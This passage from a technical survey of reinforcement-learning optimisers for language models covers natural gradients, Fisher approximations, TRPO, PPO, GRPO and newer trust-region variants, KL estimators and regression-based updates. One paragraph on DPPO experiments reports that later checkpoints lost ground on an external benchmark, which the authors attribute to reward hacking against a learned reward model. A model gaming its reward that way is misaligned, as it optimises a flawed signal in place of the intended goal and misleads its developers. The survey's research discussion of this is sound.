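π_(k+1)(y|x) ∝ π_k(y|x) exp(η w · φ(x, y))

The update is still multiplicative weights, at every step size, with fitted advantages in place of the true ones. If the features can express the true advantages, the update is the same as it would be with them. The same holds at each prefix of a token-level model if training changes only the output matrix. This is unusual, but Tomihari does it in the first stage of a two-stage method, though with ordinary gradients.

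One property of the tabular case does not carry over. The natural gradient step need not be the best KL-penalised step within the model's own set of policies. For responses as actions and no penalty to π_ref, the exact step from θ_k to θ satisfies

F(θ)(θ − θ_k) = η∇J(θ)

This is the natural gradient equation evaluated at the new policy instead of the old one. The exact step therefore solves the same regression, but weights responses by their new probabilities. If the three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 3, the natural step raises θ by 0.179 at η = 0.5 and the exact step raises it by 0.172. At η = 4, the natural step raises θ by 1.43 and the exact step by 1.21. In a full table the fit has no error, so the weights make no difference and the two steps are the same.

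With a neural network, the update also loses its exact multiplicative form. The logits f_θ depend nonlinearly on the weights, so a step ηw changes them by ηw · ∇f_θ plus an error of order η². Agarwal and colleagues bound this error by assuming that the gradient of log π changes at a limited rate as the weights move. The step also changes the features ∇f_θ, so the next regression has to use new ones. Smaller steps reduce the error from curvature but do not improve a poor regression fit.

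A large network also has far more weights than a batch has samples. If the sampled scores are linearly independent, the regression can match every sampled advantage exactly, but it has many solutions that do so, and these can have very different effects on responses outside the batch.

### Computing the step without the full matrix

The Fisher matrix F has one row and one column for each of the model's weights. For a model with 600 million weights, which is small by current standards, F has 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and would take up about 1.4 million terabytes at four bytes each. Practical methods therefore avoid storing it.

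Multiplying F by a vector v is much cheaper than building F:

Fv = E_π[(ψ · v) ψ]

This product has the form of a policy gradient with ψ · v in place of the advantage. Conjugate gradient solves Fw = ∇J using only such products. In the three-response example, it starts from zero, and its first iteration gives (−0.417, 0.208, 0.208), a multiple of the ordinary gradient. The second gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5), the exact pseudo-inverse result. A program that stops after one iteration therefore takes an ordinary gradient step with a well-chosen length. Large networks need many more iterations, and each requires further passes through the network. Sun (2026), in *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)*, gives this extra computation as a reason why large-scale reinforcement learning rarely uses natural policy gradients directly.

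K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) simplifies the matrix instead. In a linear layer, the weight gradient from one position is the outer product of the layer's input a and the gradient δ with respect to its output. The layer's block of F is the average of the Kronecker product of aaᵀ and δδᵀ. K-FAC replaces this with the Kronecker product of their separate averages, as if a and δ were independent. Inverting the block then requires inverting only two small matrices. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors together have about 34 million.

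Even this is a lot of memory for a large model. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink language models, the footprint is often three times that of Adam. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, consider K-FAC infeasible for language models, although Jukić and Titov used it to train one by self-distillation. Whether it is feasible presumably depends on the size of the model and on how many layers use K-FAC.

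The cheapest approximation is in Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients*. They estimate F from a single sampled action, add damping, and invert the result with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(λI + ψψᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − ψψᵀ / (λ + ‖ψ‖²))

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights. But the gradient from the same sample is Aψ, and multiplying it by this inverse gives Aψ/(λ + ‖ψ‖²). This points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, so the formula changes only how much each sample counts. For speed, most of the experiments instead build the matrix from the average score of 1,000 samples. Because scores average to zero and are uncorrelated, the expected outer product of that average with itself is only a thousandth of F. With ordinary damping, the update is therefore close to a plain gradient step.

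Huo and colleagues compared their method with SGD (stochastic gradient steps), Adam, conjugate gradient and K-FAC on nine control tasks, with five random seeds each. Their method had the highest average return on five tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it scored 2,936 against 1,766 for conjugate gradient, though with a standard deviation of 946. On Humanoid it scored 4,625 and SGD 4,539, a difference well within the variation between seeds. On Pendulum it scored −2,226, far below conjugate gradient's −190. K-FAC did badly on several tasks, but Huo and colleagues ran it without the limit on step size that usually accompanies it. Because the batch version of their method stays so close to an ordinary gradient, these results are weak evidence about the value of the Fisher matrix and may instead reflect a good choice of step length.

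Sun keeps more of the geometry by working with samples instead of weights. Stack the scores of B samples as the rows of a matrix H and their advantages in a vector A. The damped natural gradient estimated from the batch is

(λI + HᵀH/B)⁻¹ HᵀA/B = Hᵀ(λB·I + HHᵀ)⁻¹A

The matrix on the left has a row for every weight, while the one on the right has a row for every sample, so with 512 samples the program inverts a 512 by 512 matrix. The right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient, up to a constant factor, with (λB·I + HHᵀ)⁻¹A in place of the advantages. In the three-response example with exact averages and vanishing damping, the transformed advantages are (−0.83, 0, 5). Multiplying them by the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as the ordinary gradient does, gives the natural direction (−0.5, 0, 0.5).

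Sun's method applies this transformation to one small batch after another, refining the same estimate each time. On simulated robots and on Procgen, a set of video games, it performed as well as or better than established natural-gradient methods. Sun reports no language-model experiments. Storing H would be difficult for a language model, because the scores for 512 responses and 600 million weights take up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

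### Trials on language models

There is little evidence that natural-gradient steps help large language models. The most direct trial is *ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025), which avoids storing H by treating each layer separately during backpropagation. One variant applies the sample-based formula to a small batch within each layer. A simpler variant estimates how much KL divergence each response's gradient would cause and shrinks the gradients that would cause the most. This variant only rescales whole gradients, so a single response still pushes each layer in the ordinary direction, but the total over many responses can point in a different direction.

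The simpler variant requires estimating the Fisher norm from few samples. To do this, Abrahamsen assumes that the gradient contributions from different positions are uncorrelated. The decomposition of F shows that the scores of different tokens are exactly uncorrelated, but this does not imply the same for the contributions from different positions. Activations at one position affect all later tokens, so a single token's score is spread over several positions. Abrahamsen acknowledges that the assumption is a heuristic.

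The experiments used Qwen-3 0.6B, trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without a KL penalty to a reference. After 50 steps, scaling by the Fisher norm and scaling by ordinary gradient length both improved the validation score, but only the Fisher version also reduced the KL divergence from the initial policy, as the theory predicts. However, the trial covers one small model and one task, with two or three runs per method. The main comparison for the simpler variant plots the best run at each point, which hides the variation between runs. All methods also passed their gradients to AdamW, which rescales each weight's update again, so the resulting step is some distance from a natural gradient.

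Melo and colleagues use the Fisher matrix to choose data. Their method, CAPO, models only the output layer and predicts how far a proposed update would move the policy and the objective. It then removes the tokens responsible for the largest shifts, fewer than 8% of the total. With a high learning rate and small batches, GRPO's policy collapsed, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO also needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO did under its standard, cautious settings, though much of that saving comes from being able to train aggressively. This is good evidence that Fisher-based estimates can detect dangerous updates, but CAPO never multiplies the gradient by an inverse Fisher matrix.

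Other work uses similar vocabulary but tests something else. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) takes natural-gradient steps on a model's internal activations while it generates text, without changing the weights. Muon, an optimiser that transforms each weight matrix's gradient as a whole, uses the averaged gradient and never estimates the covariance of the scores. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) reports higher training success with Muon for two model families, but as part of a recipe that also changes the sampling, the importance correction and the rewards. The full recipe outperformed a baseline that already used Muon.

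*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) also analyses one method and tests another. It analyses exact and sampled natural gradient steps with a logit for every response, and concludes that averaging over more past gradients should help when the learning rate is small. Its language-model experiments instead use GRPO with SGD or AdamW. On Qwen2.5-32B, a longer average in AdamW raised mean validation accuracy by nearly two percentage points. This supports the paper's advice on momentum, but the training did not use a Fisher matrix. The paper also cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that SGD can match or outperform AdamW in this kind of training. If that holds widely, AdamW's rescaling of individual weights adds little there. The comparison does not show whether the full Fisher matrix, which also accounts for interactions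 between weights, would add more.

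## Approximating the update with TRPO and PPO

Few developers multiply a language model's gradient by an inverse Fisher matrix. Most use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or its relative GRPO, which are based on a natural-gradient method called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Schulman and colleagues introduced TRPO in 2015 and PPO in 2017. All three are meant to keep the new policy close to π_k, the policy that generated the batch, but they measure closeness differently.

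### The TRPO step

To judge a new policy π on responses that π_k has written, TRPO weights each token's advantage by the importance ratio ω_t:

L(π) = E_(π_k)[Σ_t ω_t A_t], with ω_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_k(y_t|s_t)

If we treat the whole response as one action, L(π) is exactly the average of A under π. If each token is an action, L ignores how updating the policy changes the prefixes it reaches, so L matches the change in expected reward only to first order around π_k. TRPO maximises L subject to KL(π_k‖π) ≤ δ.

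The algorithm replaces L with its linear approximation ⟨g, d⟩, where g is the policy gradient and d the change in the parameters, and replaces the KL divergence with ½ dᵀFd. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the quantity to maximise is

⟨g, d⟩ − λ(½ dᵀFd − δ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = F⁻¹g/λ. A linear objective always uses up the whole limit, so ½ gᵀF⁻¹g/λ² = δ, which determines λ and gives the TRPO step:

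θ_(k+1) = θ_k + √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g

This is a natural gradient step whose η follows from δ. For a tabular softmax policy, gᵀF†g is the variance of the advantages, so η = √(2δ/Var(A)). In the three-response example, the variance at π_ref is 0.1125, so δ = 0.0141 gives η = 0.5 and the same policy as before, (0.522, 0.335, 0.143). Doubling every reward would halve η and leave the step unchanged.

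The formula gives only a proposed step because it rests on two approximations, so TRPO follows it with a line search. The search shortens the step until the KL divergence measured on the batch is at most δ and L has increased. In the example, the true KL(π_ref‖π_1) is 0.0148, which is above the limit. Shortening the step by a fifth reduces it to 0.0094.

Near the KL-regularised optimum π*, the adjusted advantages shrink, but a fixed δ keeps the step the same size. For a tabular policy, ηβ ≈ √(δ / KL(π_k‖π*)), so once the remaining divergence falls below δ, ηβ exceeds 1 and the step overshoots π*. The line search may still accept the step, because L rises if the adjusted rewards are held fixed at their π_k values. The policy then jumps back and forth across π* without getting closer, unless δ shrinks during training.

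TRPO's theoretical justification is a lower bound on the improvement in expected reward. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models. It uses total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For responses of at most T tokens and rewards between −ξ and ξ, the true improvement is at least

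L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

where D is the largest TV distance between the two next-token distributions after any prefix, and L′ is L with the reward in place of the advantage and ω_t − 1 in place of ω_t. Since L′ cannot exceed 2ξTD, the bound can be positive only if D is below 1/(T − 1). For responses of 1,000 tokens this is about 0.001, whereas the limits that Qi and colleagues use in training are 0.15 or 0.2. They also prove a bound that subtracts 4ξ times the expected sum of the TV distances along a response. L′ is never more than half of that amount, so this bound cannot certify any improvement. The theory gives a reason to limit each step but little help in choosing the limit.

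### PPO with a KL penalty

PPO avoids the Fisher matrix by taking ordinary gradient steps on an objective that discourages large changes. In one version, the objective is

L(π) − (1/η) E_(π_k)[Σ_t KL(π_k(·|s_t)‖π(·|s_t))]

and a round of training goes as follows:

1. The current policy π_k writes a batch of responses, and the program stores the log-probability of every sampled token.
2. The program scores the responses and computes the advantages, which stay fixed for the rest of the round.
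3. It takes a gradient step on the objective using part of the batch. Every ratio ω_t equals 1 at this point.
4. It recomputes the ratios with the new weights and takes another step on the next part, sometimes passing through the batch several times.
5. The resulting policy becomes π_(k+1), and the next round starts with new responses.

The penalty is KL(π_k‖π), whereas mirror descent penalises KL(π‖π_k), and reversing the order changes the exact solution. For whole responses, the derivative condition for maximising ⟨r, p⟩ − (1/η) KL(π_k‖p) is r + π_k/(ηp) = λ, which gives

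p(y) = π_k(y) / (η(λ − r(y)))

with λ above the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward now appears in a denominator instead of an exponent. To first order in η, both solutions multiply each probability by 1 + ηA, but the second-order term is twice as large in the ratio form. Starting from π_ref:

| η | Exponential solution (mirror descent) | Ratio solution (penalised PPO) |
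|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.522, 0.335, 0.143) | (0.518, 0.330, 0.152) |
| 4 | (0.072, 0.268, 0.660) | (0.145, 0.140, 0.715) |

At η = 4 the ratio solution keeps twice as much probability on the worst response, since KL(π_k‖p) becomes large when p gives little probability to a response that is likely under π_k. TRPO's constraint uses the KL divergence with its arguments in the same order, so an exact solution would also have the ratio form. But the algorithm uses only the quadratic approximation of the KL, which is the same for both orders. On a tabular softmax its step is therefore exactly multiplicative weights, as derived earlier for the natural gradient, which makes the implemented algorithm closer to mirror descent than an exact solution would be.

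### The penalty has no effect on the first step

Any KL divergence to π_k has zero gradient at π_k, so the first gradient step of each round is an ordinary policy-gradient step for any η. The penalty affects the direction only from the second step, once the policy has moved.

Suppose that the example uses a tabular softmax, η = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1 for the inner steps. The first step raises the second and third logits equally, as the ordinary gradient always does at π_ref. Later steps separate them:

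| Inner steps | Policy | Third logit's rise minus the second's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.545, 0.341, 0.114) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.532, 0.345, 0.123) | 0.063 |
| 4 | (0.525, 0.340, 0.135) | 0.173 |
| 8 | (0.520, 0.333, 0.147) | 0.277 |
| Limit | (0.518, 0.330, 0.152) | 0.322 |

In the quadratic approximation, the total change in the logits after n inner steps with learning rate α is

d_n = η[I − (I − αF/η)ⁿ]A

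For n = 1 this is αFA, the ordinary gradient step. As n grows it approaches ηA, the natural gradient step. Progress is slowest in the directions where F is small, which are those involving rare responses. A response of probability p needs roughly η/(αp) inner steps, so one with probability 0.001 would need several hundred in this example.

Mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO; Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2022) depends on these later steps. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as solving the trust-region problem approximately, by taking several gradient steps on an objective that contains a Bregman divergence. With a single step per batch, such a method is an ordinary policy gradient, and language-model training is often close to that case. Going by the batch sizes in the 2026 experiments described below, each round has two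 to eight gradient steps, and each step within a pass uses different responses.

### PPO with clipping

The more common version of PPO has no divergence in its objective. For each sampled token it maximises

min(ω_t A_t, clip(ω_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t)

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearest endpoint, and ε is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with ω_t until the ratio reaches 1 + ε and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, it rises as ω_t falls and is flat below 1 − ε. The token's gradient is ω_t A_t ∇ log π(y_t|s_t) on the sloping part and zero on the flat part. A token whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction, for example one with a positive advantage and a ratio of 0.7, always keeps its gradient.

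GRPO uses the same clipped term but needs no second network to estimate the advantages. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All tokens of a response share this advantage. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of GRPO that subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence to π_ref at every token, then averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses.

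Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the reference penalty. If a prompt's rewards have standard deviation σ, the division scales the reward gradient by 1/σ, which has the same effect on the optimum as replacing β with βσ. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. The effective penalty therefore differs between prompts and changes as the policy improves.

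Clipping stops the objective from increasing as the policy moves further, but it does not pull the policy back. In the three-response example with ε = 0.2, the clipped objective is at its maximum for every policy that gives the first response at most 0.48, the second at least 0.36 and the third at least 0.12. Both (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) and (0, 0.88, 0.12) therefore maximise it, whereas the exact mirror-descent step has one solution. Gradient steps from π_ref normally stop soon after reaching this region, but where they stop depends on the parameterisation, the learning rate and the number of steps. In a network with shared weights, updates for other tokens can also move a clipped token's probability further beyond its limit.

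Clipping also acts on the ratio of the sampled token, not on the whole distribution. The TV distance at a prefix is ½ E_(π_k)[|ω_t − 1|], so |ω_t − 1| is in effect a single-token estimate of twice that distance. Qi and colleagues argue that this estimate is too noisy for vocabularies with a long tail of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10, far outside the clipping interval, even though less than 0.001 of probability has moved. A fall from 0.9 to 0.73 moves 0.17 of probability, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the interval. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, KL(π_k‖π) is about 0.0007 for the first change and 0.089 for the second, roughly 130 times as large.

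### Limits on the distribution instead of the ratio

Three methods from 2026 replace the fixed ratio interval. Like PPO, DPPO (Qi and colleagues) cuts the gradient only for updates that move away from the sampling policy, but it does so when an estimate of the divergence from that policy exceeds a limit. Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary for every token would take too much memory, so DPPO groups all tokens other than the sampled one into a single outcome. The TV distance is then |π(y_t|s_t) − π_k(y_t|s_t)|. A variant that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

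BandPO, by Li and colleagues, keeps clipping but sets separate bounds for each token. For a token of probability p, it finds the highest and lowest ratios that any distribution within a given divergence of π_k can have. The bounds are 1 ± δ/p for TV distance and 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p) for the χ² divergence, limited to possible ratios. The bounds for KL divergence have no such formula, so they need a numerical solver.

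The KL versions of DPPO and BandPO turn out to have the same boundary. Li and colleagues prove that the most extreme distribution rescales all the other tokens by a common factor. For such a distribution, the full divergence equals DPPO's two-outcome divergence. Both papers mainly use a KL limit of 0.05, so both cut the gradient at the same token probabilities, and a program can check the two-outcome KL directly without solving for BandPO's bounds. The table gives the limits for two tokens:

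| Rule | A token at 0.0001 can rise to | A token at 0.9 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | 0.72 |
| DPPO, probability shift of at most 0.15 | 0.1501 | 0.75 |
| DPPO or BandPO, KL(π_k‖π) of at most 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.78 |

Mirror descent does not clearly support the new limits. With one η for all prefixes, the exact step multiplies a token's probability by exp(ηA) and normalises, so the ratio depends on the advantage and hardly at all on how rare the token is. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.049 would require ηA of about 6. A separate limit at each prefix is more like TRPO applied to that prefix alone. If one rare token with probability p has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the variance of the advantages is only p(1 − p), so TRPO uses a large η and the ratio becomes about 1 + √(2δ(1 − p)/p). Apart from the factor of 2, this is BandPO's χ² bound. So whether a fixed ratio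 limit is a mistake depends on whether each prefix should have its own divergence limit or all prefixes should share one η.

The experiments favour limits that depend on probability, with some qualifications. Qi and colleagues first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should reach 100%. DPPO nearly did, while methods without any limit collapsed even at very low learning rates. At most 0.5% of updates caused the damage. To prevent collapse, it was enough to block only the updates that lowered a sampled token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent it.

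Some of this instability arises because the program that generates text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, so the ratios differ from 1 before any update. Neither mirror descent nor the original PPO was designed for this mismatch. Qi and colleagues found that the limit must refer to the probabilities from the generating program. When they changed only this and used recomputed probabilities, DPPO collapsed too.

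On larger models, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO in five configurations. With a learned reward model, DPPO raised the reward of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 51.3 after 150 steps, while GRPO raised it to 36.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an external comparison of responses, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the initial model. After 450 steps, DPPO's reward was 70.3 and GRPO's was 45.2, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A better optimiser takes less time to reach the region where the reward model is unreliable, and limiting each step does not prevent this.

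Li and colleagues compared BandPO with standard GRPO and with Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The scores are average accuracies in per cent over three sets of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | BandPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
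| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO's gains over Clip-Higher are modest, and on the 3B model they depend on the KL limit. With limits of 0.03 and 0.10, BandPO scored 20.4 and 20.3, no better than Clip-Higher. The evidence about the mechanism is stronger. Under fixed clipping limits, about a fifth of all clipping affected increases in the probability of tokens that were below 0.2, and in the first 50 steps of standard GRPO the share reached 60%. BandPO reduced this share to almost zero and finished with a policy entropy of about 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO.

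Yao and colleagues object that DPPO still discards a token's gradient once it has crossed the limit. Their method, DRPO (June 2026), subtracts a smooth penalty from each token's objective:

ω_t A_t − (|A_t|/2δ) π_k(y_t|s_t)(ω_t − 1)²

DRPO's penalty multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − |π − π_k|/δ when the update is moving away from π_k. The factor reaches zero at a probability shift of δ and turns negative beyond it, so the gradient then moves the policy back toward π_k. Averaged over tokens, the penalty is the squared Euclidean distance between π and π_k, weighted by |A|, so DRPO uses the Euclidean geometry that mirror descent was meant to replace.

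Its advantage is less noise. A sampled penalty based on KL(π_k‖π) depends on ω_t, which can be very large for a rare token, whereas a probability shift never exceeds 1. In Yao and colleagues' samples, 7.8% of tokens had a probability of at most 0.01. They also show that sampled KL penalties stop a token at a fixed ratio, which they consider a flaw. This behaviour follows directly from the exact solution, in which the ratio is 1/(η(λ − r)) however rare the response is. KL geometry itself therefore conflicts with reliable estimation from a few samples.

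In each of six training settings, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods and outperformed a plain KL penalty. With no limit, accuracy fell during training in three settings, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. But the paper gives δ = 12.5 for DRPO, which is hard to reconcile with its formula. Since a probability cannot shift by more than 1, the factor would stay between 0.92 and 1.08, and the gradient would never reverse. Either the penalty was almost inactive or 12.5 is a coefficient such as 1/(2δ), which would make δ 0.04. Until that is clear, the results are weak evidence for the paper's claim that the corrective pull explains DRPO's performance.

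### The reference penalty: in the reward or in the loss

Developers apply the penalty for diverging from π_ref in one of two places, which correspond to the two penalised mirror-descent updates. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes putting it in the reward. The program subtracts β log(π_k/π_ref) when it scores the responses, and this penalty stays fixed during the inner steps. Because it is fixed, the round's objective contains the term E_π[r − β log(π_k/π_ref)], which is linear in π. With a penalty of (1/η) KL(π‖π_k), the exact solution is therefore the linearised update.

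GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss and recomputes it for the new policy at every inner step. If the program differentiates the penalty correctly and fully solves the round's problem, the result is the exact-penalty update. With one gradient step per batch, putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss gives the same expected update for whole responses, because the two gradients agree at π_k. Over many inner steps, only the reward version can overshoot π* when ηβ > 1.

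For token sequences, a penalty in the reward also affects the advantages of all earlier tokens, provided the program adds up the later penalties. A penalty in the loss usually covers each next-token distribution separately and treats the prefixes as given. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that such a loss penalty gives only part of the gradient, because each token also affects which prefixes come later.

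For example, suppose a policy and its reference both choose the first token a or b with probability 0.5. Their next-token distributions have a divergence of 1 after a and are identical after b. The total divergence is therefore 0.5, and the policy could reduce it by choosing a less often. The derivative of the total divergence with respect to the logit of a is 0.5 · 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.25, but the token-level loss gives this logit a gradient of zero because the first-token distributions are identical. Tang and Munos recover the full gradient by multiplying each token's score by the sum of the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) from that token onwards, as a penalty in the reward does.

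### Which KL divergence GRPO differentiates

Programs estimate the KL divergence to π_ref from sampled tokens or responses. With v = π_ref(y)/π(y) and y drawn from π, three estimators are common:

- k1 = −log v
- k2 = ½ (log v)²
- k3 = v − 1 − log v

The average of k1 is KL(π‖π_ref) by definition. GRPO uses k3, which usually varies less between samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof that its average is also KL(π‖π_ref): v averages to 1 under π, so v − 1 adds nothing on average. (The formula in *Reinforcement Learning* has the ratio upside down, and its version of k3 does not average to the KL divergence.)

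A correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, but the distribution they come from also depends on the weights. Tang and Munos work out what is left. Since ∇v = −v ∇ log π, differentiating k3 gives

∇k3 = (1 − v) ∇ log π

In the gradient of k3, the term ∇ log π averages to zero under π, and the other term averages to −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇ log π(y), which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). A program that uses k3 as a loss therefore reports KL(π‖π_ref) but minimises KL(π_ref‖π). The gradient of k1 averages to zero, so k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 is log(π/π_ref) ∇ log π, which averages to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), even though k2 is a biased estimate of that divergence.

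The wrong order leads to a different optimum. Maximising E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π) gives the ratio form again:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

In the example with β = 0.5, this policy is (0.272, 0.248, 0.480), while π* is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343). Its expected reward is higher than that of π* (0.604 versus 0.532), but so is its KL(π‖π_ref) (0.491 versus 0.297), which leaves the objective J_β 0.025 below its maximum. So a β chosen with k3 in the loss is not comparable with the same β in the reward. Tang and Munos confirmed the different limit in small tabular experiments. For language models, they report that the choice of gradient matters most when the divergence is large, as in distillation.

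For tokens, even the reversed divergence is only approximate, because the prefixes come from π, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) for whole responses would need prefixes from π_ref. The expectation also holds only at the first inner step, because afterwards the samples still come from π_k but the policy being differentiated has changed. Published formulas do not always show which divergence a method uses. For example, Li and colleagues write the reference penalty as KL(π‖π_ref) when they describe GRPO and as KL(π_ref‖π) in BandPO's own objective.

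To reach π*, a developer can put the penalty in the reward or use k2's gradient. For token sequences, k2's gradient also needs the later log-ratios. Logging k3 is harmless because its value is correct.

### Is clipped PPO a form of mirror descent?

PPO's clipped objective may not fully explain its success. In experiments on simulated robots, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues found in 2018 that gradient estimates from typical batches correlated poorly with the true gradient. In 2020 they attributed most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to implementation details, such as reward scaling and learning-rate schedules. Neither result concerns language models.

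The convergence theory has since improved. In *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) analyse clipped PPO with a reference penalty for a tabular softmax policy. They assume exact gradients, rewards between zero and a fixed maximum, a positive starting probability for every state, and a reference policy that gives every action at least some fixed probability. The learning rates within a round must also add up to a small enough total.

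With the penalty KL(π_ref‖π), the distance from the best objective value then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. With RLHF's usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), Liu and colleagues prove only that the gradient tends to zero, although they obtain the faster rate if training starts close enough to the optimum. The guarantee is weaker because clipping can push individual logits in the wrong direction, and nothing in this objective then stops some probabilities from approaching zero. GRPO minimises KL(π_ref‖π) through k3, but the stronger guarantee does not carry over directly because Liu and colleagues include the penalty at later states in the advantage, and GRPO does not.

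The guaranteed rate is also far too slow to explain practical results. It is proportional to the square of a lower bound on the policy's probabilities, and that bound shrinks exponentially as the inverse of the smallest reference probability grows. If the reference policy gives some token a probability of one in a million, the exponent is in the millions.

The proof treats the PPO direction as the ordinary softmax gradient plus an error, which comes partly from clipping. The condition on the learning rates keeps this error small compared with the gradient. The theorem therefore shows that clipping does little harm when the steps are small. It does not show that clipping gives the update the geometry of mirror descent, although Liu and colleagues mention an earlier analysis that places clipped PPO within a mirror-descent framework. They consider the many constants in that analysis hard to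 interpret.

The mirror-descent interpretation is best supported for TRPO, whose step on a tabular softmax policy is exactly a mirror-descent step apart from the line search. It is reasonable for PPO with a KL penalty and enough inner steps, though the KL arguments are in the opposite order. Clipped PPO with a few steps per batch is more accurately described as ordinary policy gradient with clipping to discourage large policy changes. In the tabular case, the log-ratio log(π_(k+1)/π_k) distinguishes the two kinds of update. Up to a constant shared by all responses, it equals ηA after a mirror-descent step and απ_kA after an ordinary gradient step, so in the second case it also depends on how probable the response was under π_k.

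## Fitting the update by regression on log-probability ratios

A program can also use the log-ratio log(π_(k+1)/π_k) of an exact mirror-descent step as a training target. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update and dividing by η gives

(1/η) log(π_(k+1)(y|x) / π_k(y|x)) = r(x, y) − b(x), with b(x) = (1/η) log E_(π_k)[exp(η r(x, y))]

b(x) is the log-mean-exponential of the rewards. In the three-response example with η = 0.5, b(x) is 0.280, so the left-hand side must be −0.280, 0.220 and 0.720 for the three responses.

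### From policy improvement to least squares

The identity suggests a squared loss for a candidate policy π:

L(π) = E_(π_k)[((1/η) log(π(y|x)/π_k(y|x)) − r(x, y) + b(x))²]

This loss is zero for the exact update and positive for every other policy, as long as π_k gives every response positive probability. Computing the log-ratio requires only the new log-probabilities and the ones stored when π_k generated the batch.

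Unlike PPO, the regression needs no importance ratios, because the identity holds for each response separately. The program can average the squared errors over π_k's responses without reweighting them, however many gradient steps it takes. If a response becomes 100 times as likely, its importance ratio is 100, but the log-ratio used in the regression is only 4.6.

The transfer error under the new policy can be large even when the average error under π_k is small. Huang and colleagues account for this risk in their analysis of such losses. The average error they allow shrinks exponentially as η times the largest single error grows, so they need a small enough η to limit this factor.

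### Estimating, replacing or cancelling b

Computing b exactly requires a sum over all responses. One option is to sample G responses y_1, …, y_G from π_k and put an estimate in its place:

L_norm(π) = E_(π_k)[((1/η) log(π/π_k) − r + b̂)²], with b̂ = (1/η) log((1/G) Σ_j exp(η r(x, y_j)))

The estimate approaches b as G grows. For finite G it is too low on average, because the logarithm is concave.

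The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 replaced b with the mean reward r̄(x) = E_(π_k)[r(x, y)], which leaves the advantage as the target:

L_mean(π) = E_(π_k)[((1/η) log(π/π_k) − r + r̄)²]

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, cancels b by comparing two responses y and y′ to the same prompt:

L_pair(π) = E_(π_k)[((1/η) log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − (1/η) log(π(y′)/π_k(y′)) − (r(y) − r(y′)))²]

Huang and colleagues analyse the variant in this formula, which draws both responses independently from π_k. The original method can also draw the second response from another distribution, such as the base policy.

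A short calculation shows how the losses differ. Let e(y) = (1/η) log(π(y)/π_k(y)) − A(y) be the error of the log-ratio relative to the advantage, V(π) its variance under π_k, and D(π) = KL(π_k‖π). The average of e under π_k is −D(π)/η. An average square is the variance plus the square of the average, so for a single prompt

- with the exact b, the loss is V(π) + (D(π) − D(π̂))²/η², where π̂ is the exact update;
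- with the mean reward, the loss is V(π) + D(π)²/η²;
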